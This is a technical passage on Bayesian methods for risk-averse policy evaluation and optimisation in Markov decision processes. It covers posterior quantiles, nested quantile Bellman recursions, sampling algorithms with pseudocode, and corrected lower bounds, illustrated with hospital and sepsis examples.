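where the randomness comes from P and r(s,s′) is the reward for the move. The formula is for a single action, and a policy that randomises averages over its actions inside the brackets. The question is whether this step leaves the numbers ρ(V_P(s)) unchanged. The theorem requires that it do so for every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) in every MDP of a large class. The class allows any finite set of states and actions, any rewards and any discount factor below 1. The transition vectors of different states must be independent, and any mixture of two models in the support of the posterior must also be in it. Independent Dirichlet posteriors meet both requirements.

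Very few risk measures pass.

| Risk measure | Static model | Resampled model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | Obeys | Obeys |
| Highest possible value | Obeys | Obeys |
| Mean | Fails | Obeys |
| α-quantile, 0 < α < 1 | Fails | Fails |
| CVaR, 0 < α < 1 | Fails | Fails |

The list stays the same if the equation has to hold only for the best achievable value, rather than for the value of each policy. The only cautious measure on the list is the lowest possible value, which for a Dirichlet posterior is the uninformative worst case over all conceivable models.

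The proof begins with an MDP much like the one with states L and R, except that the probability Z of moving to L is also unknown. By adjusting the rewards, Benyamine and colleagues can give L and R any independent bounded values X and Y whose possible values fill an interval. The Bellman equation then requires

ρ(γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y)) = ρ(γ(Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)))

This equation implies that ρ leaves constants unchanged, that ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for any c ≥ 0, and that ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) when X and Y are independent. The last property rules out both the 10% quantile and CVaR. For two independent variables uniform on [0, 1], the 10% quantile of the sum is 0.447, but the individual quantiles add up to 0.2. The 10% CVaR of the sum is 0.298, but the individual CVaRs add up to 0.1.

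To find the remaining measures, the proof uses a theorem of Mu and colleagues (2024). Any monotone, law-invariant measure that is additive over independent variables and leaves constants unchanged is a weighted average of entropic risk measures, which have the form (1/a) ln E[exp(aX)]. This expression approaches the lowest possible value of X as a falls to −∞ and the highest as a rises to +∞, and at a = 0 it is defined as the mean. Multiplying X by c has the same effect as replacing a by ca and multiplying the result by c. Since ρ must scale in proportion to X, the weights must stay the same when every a is multiplied by any positive factor. Any weight on finite nonzero values of a would then have to appear equally on infinitely many separate intervals, which is impossible because the weights sum to one, so only −∞, 0 and +∞ can carry weight.

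So ρ is a weighted average of the lowest value, the mean and the highest value, with weights b, m and c that sum to one. The starting equation also implies that ρ(XZ) = ρ(X)ρ(Z) for independent non-negative variables. Applying this to uniform variables on arbitrary intervals and matching terms gives m(1 − m)/4 + bc = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero, and one of the three weights equals 1. The one-state example rules out the mean in the static case.

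A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a continuity condition, which requires that small changes to the quantiles of a distribution cause only small changes in ρ. Because ρ adds over independent variables and scales with constants, the average of n independent copies of X has the same ρ as X. As n grows, that average converges to the mean of X, so by continuity ρ(X) must be the mean. Therefore no continuous measure works for static models, and only the mean works for resampled ones.

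Benyamine and colleagues also rule out computing the 5% quantile from a Bellman equation that uses another risk measure, such as a 20% quantile. If the numbers ρ₁(V_P(s)) satisfy a Bellman equation built from ρ₂ across the whole class, then ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the same measure.

An analyst can still run the Bellman step with a quantile in it. Each step shrinks the differences between any two sets of starting numbers by a factor of at least 1/γ, so repeating it always converges. The limit is the nested quantile value, which is 0.2 in the example with L and R, rather than the posterior quantile value of 0.447. The results also do not rule out equations that use more information than the current state, and Benyamine and colleagues mention adding variables to the state as one possible way forward.

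### Finding the policy with the best quantile

To evaluate a fixed policy, the analyst can draw models from the posterior, solve the ordinary linear equations for the policy's value in each, and take the quantile of the resulting values. This does not require a Bellman equation for quantiles. Finding the policy with the highest quantile is much harder.

With three actions in each of 50 states, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are just as many when the model is known, but the Bellman equation then lets an algorithm improve the policy one state at a time. With a quantile, the best action in one state depends on which models make the policy do badly in other states, so changes that help separately may not improve the quantile when combined. Delage and Mannor proved that finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard for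 general uncertainty, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. According to Mannor, this remains true when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

Finding the best policy is hard even without the quantile. Benyamine and colleagues cite a proof by Le Tallec (2007) that maximising a policy's average value over two equally likely models is NP-hard. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz attribute the difficulty to the number of possible policies, whatever risk measure is used. They allow any finite list of models and write the search for the best quantile as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each model that marks whether the policy may miss its target there. Solvers can find exact solutions to small programs of this kind.

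Past transitions carry information about which model is true, so a policy that uses them can outperform every memoryless policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. Benyamine and colleagues list the percentile criterion as a problem for which an optimal memoryless policy need not exist. Delage and Mannor search only among memoryless policies.

The problem is easy when the transitions are known and the rewards have a normal distribution. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights equal to the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, so the value is normal too. Its 5% quantile is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. Maximising this over the possible visit counts is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

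Averages over the tail can also be easier to optimize than a single quantile. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result of Chen and Bowling (2012) for criteria that average over quantiles with weights that never increase from the lowest quantile to the highest. For a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time. CVaR and the worst case meet this condition on the weights, but a single quantile does not, because it puts all its weight at one point above zero. When transitions are uncertain, the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Benyamine and colleagues describe the difficulty of the CVaR problem for unlimited horizons as unknown.

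### Delage and Mannor's approximation

For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor replace the quantile with an approximation to the posterior mean value. The approximation is the value of the average model plus a correction that depends on the posterior variances and covariances of the transition probabilities. In the one-state example the correction is γ²Var(X)/(1 − γ/2)³. With γ = 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, the approximation is 1.3333 + 0.0494 = 1.3827, and the exact mean is 1.3863.

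Let N* be the smallest number of observed moves for any state-action pair. Delage and Mannor prove that, for α up to 0.5, the policy that maximises this approximation has a quantile within order 1/√(αN*) of the best achievable one, with a constant that depends on the MDP. Quadrupling N* halves the bound, and lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 2.2.

Maximising the mean gives a nearly optimal quantile because the two are close when data are plentiful. The posterior standard deviation σ of a policy's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N*. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the α-quantile of any distribution is at most σ/√α below its mean and, for α up to 0.5, at most σ above it. The quantile of the policy with the best mean is therefore at most about σ + σ/√α below the best quantile, and this gap has the order given in the theorem.

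The same argument covers a policy that is optimal for the average model, without any correction, because the correction shrinks faster still, in proportion to 1/N*. The theorem therefore shows that caution matters little once every state-action pair has many observations, not that the method is cautious. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz describe the Dirichlet case as efficiently solvable, which overstates the result, because the theorem concerns an approximation. Maximising that approximation is a non-convex problem, so a solver can stop at a policy that is only locally best. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that general-purpose global optimisation still finds useful policies, and in 2007 Mannor put the practical limit at about 1,000 states.

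The bound is weakest when data on some action are scarce, which is also when a cautious estimate is most needed. For example, a hospital's records may contain thousands of cases of the usual treatment and three of an alternative. N* is then 3, however large the rest of the data set. If any treatment has never been tried in some state, N* is 0 and the theorem gives no bound.

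## Estimating the quantile for each state-action pair by sampling from the posterior

When data are scarce, Delage and Mannor's theorem does not give a useful bound, but an analyst can still estimate the quantile of a fixed policy by sampling models from the posterior and solving each one as an ordinary MDP.

### The algorithm

The method takes the Dirichlet parameters φ(s,a,s′), a quantile level α and a number of draws M. Each draw produces a complete transition model, with one random probability vector per state-action pair. To generate a vector, the computer draws a gamma-distributed number for each next state, with φ(s,a,s′) as the shape parameter, and divides each number by their total. Solving the Bellman equation under that model gives V, which is then used to compute Q for every pair. After M draws, each pair has M values of Q, and the estimate of its α-quantile is the ⌈αM⌉-th lowest,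 where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. With M = 1,000 and α = 0.05, it is the 50th lowest.

```
input: φ, r, π, γ, α, M
for m = 1, ..., M:
    for every pair (s,a):
        draw p[s,a] from Dirichlet(φ[s,a])
    P[s,s'] = sum over a of π(a|s) p[s,a,s']
    R[s]    = sum over a of π(a|s) r[s,a]
    solve (I − γP) V = R
    for every pair (s,a):
        Q[m,s,a] = r[s,a] + γ · sum over s' of p[s,a,s'] V[s']
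for every pair (s,a):
    sort Q[1,s,a], ..., Q[M,s,a] from lowest to highest
    q[s,a] = the value ranked ⌈αM⌉
output: q
```

The last step of each draw must reuse the transition vectors used to compute V. If the policy takes action a in state s and the process can return to s, then p(s,a) and V are correlated, and drawing a new vector would lose that correlation. All state-action pairs should also share the same M sampled models, so that the analyst can compare actions within each model.

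Each draw takes on the order of S²A operations to generate the vectors and compute Q, and S³ to solve the linear system, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. M draws therefore take on the order of M(S³ + S²A) operations. Sorting adds SA·M log M. Lobo and colleagues use Quick Select, which avoids the log M factor by finding one ranked value without sorting the whole list. For the sepsis model with 752 states and 25 actions, S³ is about 425 million and S²A about 14 million, so an ordinary computer should finish 1,000 draws in minutes.

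One can instead simulate long histories in each drawn model and average their rewards, which avoids solving the linear system. Valdettaro and Faisal found the exact solution more efficient than simulation for problems with fewer than 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.999. At that discount factor, a reward 4,600 steps ahead still has 1% of its original weight, so each simulated history must be very long. They add that for larger problems an iterative solver can replace the matrix inversion with a small loss of accuracy.

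### Reading the table of quantiles

Different entries in the table can come from different models. In the earlier example with states L and R, the 10% quantile is 0.2/γ for each of these states and 0.447 for the starting state. But any model in which L and R are both worth 0.2/γ makes the starting state worth 0.2, so no single model has these three values. For the same reason, averaging the entries for two actions does not give the quantile of a policy that randomises between them. The analyst should instead store V from each draw and take its quantile.

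Comparing two entries also does not show which action is probably better. The ill patient on the hospital ward has a posterior of Dirichlet(7, 4, 1) under the standard treatment, which is simple enough for an exact answer. For v up to about 0.75,

Pr(V ≤ v) ≈ 1.758 v⁷

which gives a 5% quantile of 0.601. An alternative worth exactly 0.65 would have a higher 5% quantile, but the standard treatment is better in 91% of the posterior. To find such a probability by simulation, the analyst counts the draws in which one action's Q exceeds the other's.

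An entry can also understate the benefit of switching permanently, because Q assumes a return to the policy after one step. If the probabilities for the ward's second treatment are known exactly, using it for one day and then returning to the standard treatment has a 5% quantile of 0.761. Using it every day has a certain value of 0.905, because the value no longer depends on the standard treatment's uncertain probabilities.

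Within one model, there is an exact relation between the two. If V′ is the value after permanently switching to action a in state s, then

V′(s) − V(s) = n(s) × (Q(s,a) − V(s))

where n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy, starting from s. Since n(s) is at least 1, a permanent switch helps in exactly those models where a single use helps. The share of draws with Q(s,a) above V(s) thus estimates the probability that the switch is an improvement, which is about 86% for the second treatment. The size of the improvement depends on n(s), which varies between models, so the quantile of V′ requires solving each drawn model again under the new policy.

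### How many draws are enough

For large M, the standard error of the estimated quantile is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/M) / g

where g is the posterior density of the value at its α-quantile. The error is large where the density is low, which is usually far out in the tail. For the ward, g is 0.58 at the 5% quantile, so the standard error is about 0.037 with 100 draws and 0.012 with 1,000.

Lobo and colleagues give a formula for the number of draws that keeps the error below ε with probability 1 − ζ. As ε becomes small, M approaches

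ln(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

where η is the same density as g. They state it for a single Bellman step, but the same calculation applies to any continuous quantity, including Q(s,a). For an error of at most 0.02 with probability 95%, the ward would need about 13,600 draws. The standard error above suggests that about 1,350 would do. The formula does not contain α, so it makes no allowance for the fact that the number of draws below a 5% quantile varies much less than the number below the median. It gives a safe number of draws rather than the smallest sufficient one. To cover every pair at once, the analyst can divide ζ by the number of pairs. For the 18,800 pairs of the sepsis model, this multiplies M by about 3.7 if the densities are similar.

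Both formulas require the density, which the analyst would have to estimate. The ranked values give an error range without it, because the number of draws below the true α-quantile has a binomial distribution with M trials and probability α, whatever the shape of the posterior. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.05, the true quantile lies between the 37th and 65th lowest values with about 95% probability. On the ward, these two values would typically be about 0.58 and 0.62.

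The smallest of 59 draws gives a quick check on the 5% quantile. All 59 draws lie above the quantile with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the smallest lies below it with probability of about 95%. The same check on the 1% quantile takes 299 draws. If the smallest draw is still acceptable to the hospital, it can stop there. The smallest draw is too pessimistic as an estimate of the quantile, however. On average, only one sixtieth of the posterior lies below the smallest of 59 draws, which on the ward corresponds to a value of about 0.51 rather than 0.60. The 95% probability also applies to each state-action pair separately. In the sepsis model, the smallest of 59 draws would lie above the quantile for about 900 of the 18,800 pairs. With 251 draws per pair, the smallest draw would lie below the quantile for every pair with probability 95%.

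The guarantee holds on average even when M is small. Given the data, the true value and the M simulated values are independent draws from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to take any rank among them. It lies below the k-th lowest simulated value with probability k/(M + 1). With 59 draws and α = 0.05, the algorithm returns the third lowest, and the probability is 3/60, exactly 5%. However, individual runs are less reliable when M is small. The share of the posterior below the third lowest of 59 draws has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across runs, compared with 0.7 points for the 50th lowest of 1,000 draws.

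Song and colleagues estimate a 10% quantile by taking the 15th lowest of 147 draws. They set the number of draws in proportion to α(1 − α)/g², where g is the posterior density at the α-quantile, which they approximate with the standard normal density. If the posterior is normal, this gives a standard error of about 14% of the posterior standard deviation. The same rule gives 79 draws for the median, 224 for the 5% quantile and 697 for the 1% quantile. They average their estimates over 100 independent runs, which removes most of the sampling error from their plots. A hospital has only one data set and cannot average in this way, but it can easily take several thousand draws.

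### The bias of plug-in estimates

A common shortcut is to estimate a single model and solve it, which gives a plug-in estimate. Mannor and colleagues work out its error by expanding the matrix inverse. Let P be the true transition matrix under the policy, Δ the error in the estimated one, and X = (I − γP)⁻¹, whose entry X(s,x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x starting from s. With known rewards, the estimated value is

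V + γXΔV + γ²XΔXΔV + …

The first-order term averages to zero because observed frequencies are unbiased. Errors in different states' transition vectors are independent, so their products also average to zero. The second-order term does not average to zero when the process can return to a state, because the same error then enters the product twice. A process that never revisits a state therefore has no bias of this kind.

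Like the correction in Delage and Mannor's approximation, this bias shrinks faster than the standard deviation as data accumulate. Mannor and colleagues split the mail-order company's data into segments of about 1.6 million observations. At a discount factor of 0.98, they found an average bias of 0.42% of the value and a standard deviation of 3.33%. At 0.996, the bias was 2.38% and the standard deviation 5.26%. They had concluded in their 2004 paper that correcting the bias is not useful because the variance is typically far more important.

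Choosing the policy from the same data used to evaluate it creates a larger bias. When Mannor and colleagues optimised the mailing policy on 1% of the data, its estimated value exceeded its value on separate data by an average of about 6.3% of the true optimum. They propose choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on the rest, though a larger evaluation sample leaves less data for finding a good policy.

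### Formulas for the posterior mean and variance

The expansion also applies to a posterior, with Δ now the difference between the unknown true model and the posterior mean model. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in the *Electronic Companion* to their paper, give the resulting formulas for Dirichlet posteriors. With known rewards, the leading term of the variance simplifies to

Var(V(s)) ≈ γ² Σₓ X(s,x)² Σₐ π(a|x)² σ²(x,a) / (φ₀(x,a) + 1)

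Here φ₀(x,a) is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters for the pair, σ²(x,a) is the variance of the next state's value under the posterior mean vector, and the policy's values and X come from the posterior mean model. A pair contributes most when the policy visits it often, its possible next states differ widely in value, and its counts are low. This breakdown helps an analyst decide where more data would help most, which a list of sampled values does not directly show. The calculation requires inverting one matrix instead of solving M linear systems.

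On the ward, the posterior mean model gives V = 0.811. The second-order formulas give a mean of 0.809 and a standard deviation of 0.105, and the exact figures are 0.808 and 0.103. The formulas are more accurate here than the theory guarantees. In 2004, Mannor and colleagues showed that the neglected terms shrink quickly if a matrix norm of Δ is below (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.95 this limit is 0.053, and with only nine patient-days of data, the errors in the ward's transition probabilities are much larger. The formulas still work because a patient spends only about one and a half discounted days in the ill state, so errors have little time to compound. They could be much less accurate with a discount factor of 0.999 and a process that lasts hundreds of steps. Valdettaro and Faisal make the same objection to Delage and Mannor's policy search, which relies on a second-order expansion of this kind.

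*A variance analysis for POMDP policy evaluation* later extended the idea to partially observable MDPs, proposing bias and variance estimates for them. In these problems, the decision maker sees only signals about the state and must also estimate how those signals relate to it.

### Mean minus z standard deviations

If the posterior of a value is normal, its α-quantile is the mean minus z times the standard deviation, with z = 0.842 for the 20% quantile, 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. Mannor and colleagues applied a standard test to value estimates from 250 segments of the catalogue data and found no evidence against normality. At a discount factor of 0.98, 95.5% of the estimates fell within two calculated standard deviations of the full-data value. At 0.996, 92.2% did, a decline they attribute to the second-order approximation.

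When there are few observations and a bad outcome is rare, the posterior is skewed and the normal approximation is inaccurate. The table compares the approximation with the exact quantiles for the ward and for the single uncertain action with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The approximation uses the exact mean and standard deviation, so any error comes from the shape of the distribution.

| Example and level | Exact quantile | Normal approximation |
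|---|---|---|
| Ward, 20% | 0.733 | 0.722 |
| Ward, 5% | 0.601 | 0.639 |
| Ward, 1% | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), 20% | 0.153 | 0.143 |
| Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), 5% | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), 1% | −0.007 | 0.058 |
| Dirichlet(100, 100, 10), 5% | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Dirichlet(100, 100, 10), 1% | 0.140 | 0.148 |

The approximation is slightly too low at the 20% level and too high further down the tail, where a cautious analyst would use it. In the two small-data examples, about 3.5% of the posterior lies below the approximate 1% quantile. The normal curve also puts about 8% of the ward's posterior probability above 0.95, the value if recovery were certain. If the rare outcome were good instead of bad, the posterior would be skewed the other way and the approximation would be too low in the lower tail.

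Lobo and colleagues offer a more conservative version, in which √(2 ln(1/α)) replaces z. It is a valid lower bound if the posterior is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound can fail for a skewed posterior if the analyst uses the posterior's variance. For Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) at the 1% level, it gives 0.018, which is above the exact quantile of −0.007.

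An analyst could also estimate the mean and standard deviation from the draws and apply the normal formula. If the posterior is normal, this needs only about half as many draws as the ranked value for the same accuracy at the 5% level. But extra draws take little computation, so the saving is small compared with the risk that the posterior is not normal.

Valdettaro and Faisal's method also uses moments, but it draws models from the posterior and does not assume normality. For each drawn model, it solves one linear system for the value and a second, with γ² in place of γ, for the variance of the total reward around that value. It uses these values and variances to estimate the epistemic and chance parts of the total variance. To estimate the quantile, the analyst only needs to sort the values already computed.

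### Recursions for the variance and the whole distribution

Another line of work looks for a Bellman-type equation for the posterior variance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, prove that the variance U(s) satisfies

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σₐ,ₛ′ π(a|s) p̄(s′|s,a) U(s′)

where p̄ is the posterior mean model. The local term u(s) is the variance of the next state's mean value under p̄, minus the average over models of the variance of the next state's value within each model. Subtracting the second part removes the variation due to chance. Earlier equations of this type gave only an upper bound on the variance. In a small example, Luis and colleagues found a true variance of 15.7 and a bound of 21.3, which is 36% too high. In terms of the standard deviation, which determines the quantile, the excess is about 16%.

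The proof requires independent transition vectors and a process that never visits a state twice. A Dirichlet posterior with a positive parameter for every next state violates the second condition, because the process can then return to a state it has already visited. Luis and colleagues acknowledge this. Since the equation can then produce negative variances, they replace negative local terms with zero.

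Cycles can also make the estimated standard deviation too small. In the earlier one-state process with γ = 1/2, the true posterior standard deviation of the value is 0.280. The recursion gives 0.216, even with the exact local term, and the older "upper bound" gives 0.214, because both ignore the correlation between the probability of staying and the value. A quantile based on either estimate would not be cautious enough.

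For finite problems, the recursion also saves little work. Luis and colleagues estimate u(s) by sampling models and solving each one, which already gives the spread of the sampled values. They use the variance mainly to guide exploration. In a seven-room grid with cycles, the agent learned faster when the recursion guided exploration than when the raw spread did, which they attribute to the raw spread's larger variance estimates. Smaller estimates may suit exploration, but a cautious evaluation needs accurate ones. The recursion is more useful with continuous states, where there is no table of values and a neural network can learn U.

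*Inferential Induction* (2020) derives the full posterior distribution of values from the posterior over MDPs. According to *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), its practical version assumes that this distribution is Gaussian. Luis, Bottero and colleagues avoid the assumption by storing m quantiles for each state. At each step, their method draws one model, applies a Bellman step to the stored quantiles, and moves each quantile slightly up or down according to how many of the results fall below it. They prove that the underlying recursion for distributions converges to the true posterior for processes without cycles.

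The stored quantiles don't record how the values of different states vary together. The update combines the j-th quantile of every next state, as if all the values rose and fell together. In the example with L and R, which has no cycles, the values of the two states are independent, and the method would give 0.2 for the starting state's 10% quantile instead of 0.447. This error makes the estimate too cautious, but ignoring the correlation created by cycles can make it too optimistic, so it is hard to predict whether the estimate for a given problem will be too low or too high.

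Luis and colleagues tested the method on a grid of three connected rooms with cycles, estimating 100 quantiles of the value from the starting state. The estimates followed the true distribution closely for both wide and narrow posteriors. The error was typically smallest near the median and largest at the extreme quantiles, which a cautious evaluation uses. Luis and colleagues describe drawing and solving whole models as inefficient and computationally demanding, which is true for very large or continuous problems. For a few hundred states it is practical, and its only error is the sampling error, which the analyst can measure and reduce.

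## Taking the quantile inside the Bellman equation

Sampling whole models evaluates one policy at a time, and searching for the best policy is much harder because the posterior quantile satisfies no Bellman equation. A common workaround is to replace the expectation in the Bellman equation, at each state-action pair, with a low quantile of the expected next-state value. The solution, called the nested quantile value, is easy to optimise, but it can be much lower than the posterior quantile value, or occasionally higher.

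### The recursion and why it converges

Let v be any list of numbers, one per state. For a fixed policy π, one step of the recursion replaces v(s) with

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ q_α(Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′))]

where p is a random vector from the Dirichlet posterior for the pair (s,a). Lobo and colleagues call this the VaR Bellman operator. To search for a policy, they replace the average over actions with the maximum.

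Repeating the step converges to the same solution from any starting point. Raising entries of v cannot lower the expected next-state value under any transition vector, so it cannot lower the quantile. Raising every entry by the same amount c raises the expected next-state value by exactly c, because probabilities sum to one, so the quantile also rises by c. If two lists u and v differ by at most c in any state, then v lies between u − c and u + c, so Tv lies between Tu − γc and Tu + γc. Each step therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which gives convergence and a unique solution. The argument also works with the maximum over actions.

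In the hospital ward example, the only unknown is what happens to an ill patient under the standard treatment. The iteration starts with a value of 0 for the ill state and counts the reward for recovery as the value of the recovered state. At the 5% level, the first step gives 0.332, which is 0.95 times the 5% quantile of the recovery probability. Further steps raise the value until it converges to 0.601, exactly the 5% posterior quantile from the sampling section.

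The nested value and the posterior quantile agree here because only one transition vector is uncertain. Under any given model, the ward's value is at least v exactly when one ordinary Bellman step from v returns at least v. So if a Bellman step from v returns less than v in 5% of the posterior, the true value is also below v in 5% of it. The same argument covers a larger process, as long as all but one of its transition vectors are known. The two can differ when two or more vectors are uncertain, as in the example with states L and R, where the nested value was 0.2 and the posterior quantile was 0.447.

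### Value iteration and its cost

Lobo and colleagues compute the best nested value from a fixed set of M sampled models:

```
input: φ, r, γ, α, M, tolerance ε
for m = 1, ..., M and every pair (s,a):
    draw p[m,s,a] from Dirichlet(φ[s,a])
u[s] = 0 for every state
repeat:
    for every pair (s,a):
        for m = 1, ..., M:
            x[m] = r[s,a] + γ · sum over s' of p[m,s,a,s'] u[s']
        q[s,a] = the value of x ranked ⌈αM⌉ from the bottom
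    u_new[s] = max over a of q[s,a]
    change = largest |u_new[s] − u[s]|
    u = u_new
until change ≤ ε(1 − γ)/γ
output: u, and the action with the highest q in each state
```

The stopping rule guarantees that u is within ε of the solution for the sampled models. Each pass takes on the order of S²AM operations, and the number of passes is at most

log(r_max / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ)

rounded up, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With r_max = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 149 passes. For a problem the size of the sepsis model, with 752 states, 25 actions and 1,000 draws, the total is about 2 trillion operations. Solving 1,000 whole models for one policy takes about 0.4 trillion, so searching all policies by the nested criterion costs only about five times as much as evaluating one policy by sampling. At γ = 0.999 the limit is about 11,500 passes, and the search costs nearly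 400 times as much.

Sampling error needs more care here than in the previous section, because each pass uses the quantiles estimated in the pass before. Lobo and colleagues show that an error in the one-step quantiles can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in the final value. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 per step could become 0.2. To cancel this factor, the analyst would need 1/(1 − γ)² times as many draws, which is 400 times as many at γ = 0.95. This is the worst case, in which the errors in all states have the same sign.

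### Bayesian risk MDPs

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) introduced the family of models that includes the nested quantile value. The decision maker acts for a fixed number of stages. At each stage, a risk measure such as the mean, a quantile or CVaR reduces the uncertain expected future cost to one number. The posterior changes after each observation, and the policy may depend on both the posterior and the state.

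Lin and colleagues chose the nested form for time consistency, which means that a plan that is optimal now remains optimal at later stages. The percentile criterion does not have this property. Suppose that a process without discounting moves to L or R with known probability 1/2 each. State R is worth an unknown amount, uniform between 0 and 1. In L the decision maker can take a certain 0.3 or an independent unknown amount with the same uniform distribution. Before the process starts, the certain option gives a 10% quantile of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The uncertain option gives 0.447/2, or about 0.22, because the two unknown amounts are unlikely both to be low, so the best plan is to take the uncertain option in L. But a decision maker who has reached L and applies the same criterion there compares 0.3 with 0.1, the 10% quantile of the unknown amount, and takes the certain option.

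Under the nested criterion, the decision maker chooses the certain amount at both times. This makes the choices consistent but lowers the guarantee from 0.22 to 0.2. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on whether the planner can commit to a plan, as a hospital that writes a protocol for all its patients often can.

Including the posterior in the state makes the original model hard to solve, because the number of possible posteriors grows exponentially with the number of stages. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, instead hold the posterior fixed over an infinite horizon, so the state is just the physical state and the best policy does not change over time. They deliberately make their conditions on the risk measure loose enough to admit the quantile, which is not "coherent" because the quantile of a total can be worse than the sum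 of the separate quantiles. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add a second risk measure for the randomness of the costs themselves and require both measures to be coherent.

With a fixed posterior, the recursion treats the transition vector as a new draw at each step. It therefore does not account for the true vector staying the same or for learning about it along the way.

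### A lower bound for every state at once

The nested value is a valid lower bound on the true value if the analyst lowers the level at each pair. Let v be the nested value of a policy that takes one action in each state, computed at level α. By the definition of a quantile, the following inequality holds in any one state with posterior probability at least 1 − α:

r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ v(s)

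Suppose that it holds in all states. Then one ordinary Bellman step under the true model P does not lower v in any state. The Bellman step is monotone, so further steps do not lower the values either. The values converge to the policy's true value V, so V(s) ≥ v(s) in every state.

It remains to find the probability that the inequality holds in all S states. The chance that it fails somewhere is at most Sα, so the level α = δ/S gives a joint guarantee of 1 − δ. Lobo and colleagues prove this version. Song and colleagues use the independence of the transition vectors, which makes the probability at least (1 − α)^S, and so they can set

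α = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S)

The gain is tiny. For δ = 0.05, the second level is at most 2.6% higher than the first, and with two states it is 0.0253 compared with 0.0250.

Lobo and colleagues state their result for every policy, but their proof assumes one action per state. A policy that randomises needs a guarantee for each action it uses, so the divisor should be the number of state-action pairs that the policy uses. A divisor of S is enough for their algorithm, which always returns a policy with one action per state. The analyst can also leave out of the count any states whose transitions are known and any that the process cannot reach from the starting state.

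The correction is needed because small risks accumulate along a path. Consider a relief delivery that must pass two checkpoints. Each checkpoint is either always open or always closed, and each is closed with posterior probability 4%, independently of the other. The delivery is worth 1 if it arrives and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. At the second checkpoint, the expected next-state value is 1 with probability 96%, so its 5% quantile is 1. The same calculation at the first checkpoint gives a nested 5% value of 1 for the whole route, as if the delivery were certain to arrive. But the probability that at least one checkpoint is closed is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the posterior 5% quantile of the route's value is 0. With 25 such checkpoints, the nested value would still be 1, although the delivery would fail with probability 64%. The corrected level for two checkpoints is 2.5%, which is below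 4%, so the nested value becomes 0.

Using CVaR instead of the quantile still requires a correction. The 5% CVaR at a single checkpoint is 0.2, since the worst 5% of the posterior consists of 4% closed and 1% open. Nesting gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the 5% CVaR of the whole route is 0, because closed routes make up more than 5% of the posterior. Nested CVaR at the corrected level is a valid bound because it never exceeds the nested quantile at that level.

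In a large problem, the quantile at the corrected level is hard to estimate by sampling. In the sepsis model with δ = 0.05, only about one draw in 15,000 would fall below it. Lobo and colleagues offer a version for normal posteriors that needs only the mean and covariance of each transition vector. At this level it subtracts 3.8 standard deviations from the mean, which can be too small a penalty when there is little data, as on the ward.

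### The price of the guarantee

A chain of two uncertain steps shows how much the nested value can lose. Suppose that a process must succeed twice to earn a reward of 1, again without discounting. The success probabilities X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The value is XY, and its mean is 0.25. For z between 0 and 1,

Pr(XY ≤ z) = z(1 − ln z)

which equals 10% at z = 0.020. The nested 10% value replaces each success probability with its own 10% quantile, giving 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010. For a corrected bound with δ = 0.1, the level is 1 − √0.9, or 0.0513, and the nested value is 0.0513² = 0.0026.

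| Estimate | Value | Posterior probability that the true value is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.25 | 60% |
| Posterior 10% quantile | 0.020 | 10% |
| Nested 10% value | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Corrected nested value | 0.0026 | 1.8% |

The bound that should hold with probability 90% holds with probability 98.2%. The proof counts a model as a failure whenever either step is worse than its quantile, but in most of those models the other step is good enough to make up for it. The uncorrected value is also safe here, unlike at the checkpoints. The analyst cannot tell which case applies without looking at the whole value.

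A policy proposed by the nested recursion is easy to check. The analyst can sample whole models from the posterior, compute the policy's value in each, and report the ordinary posterior quantile of those values. Because the reported guarantee comes from this second calculation, the recursion needs no correction, and the analyst can try different quantile levels in it. If several levels produce several policies, the analyst should draw fresh models to evaluate the chosen one, because the sample used to choose it tends to overstate its quantile.

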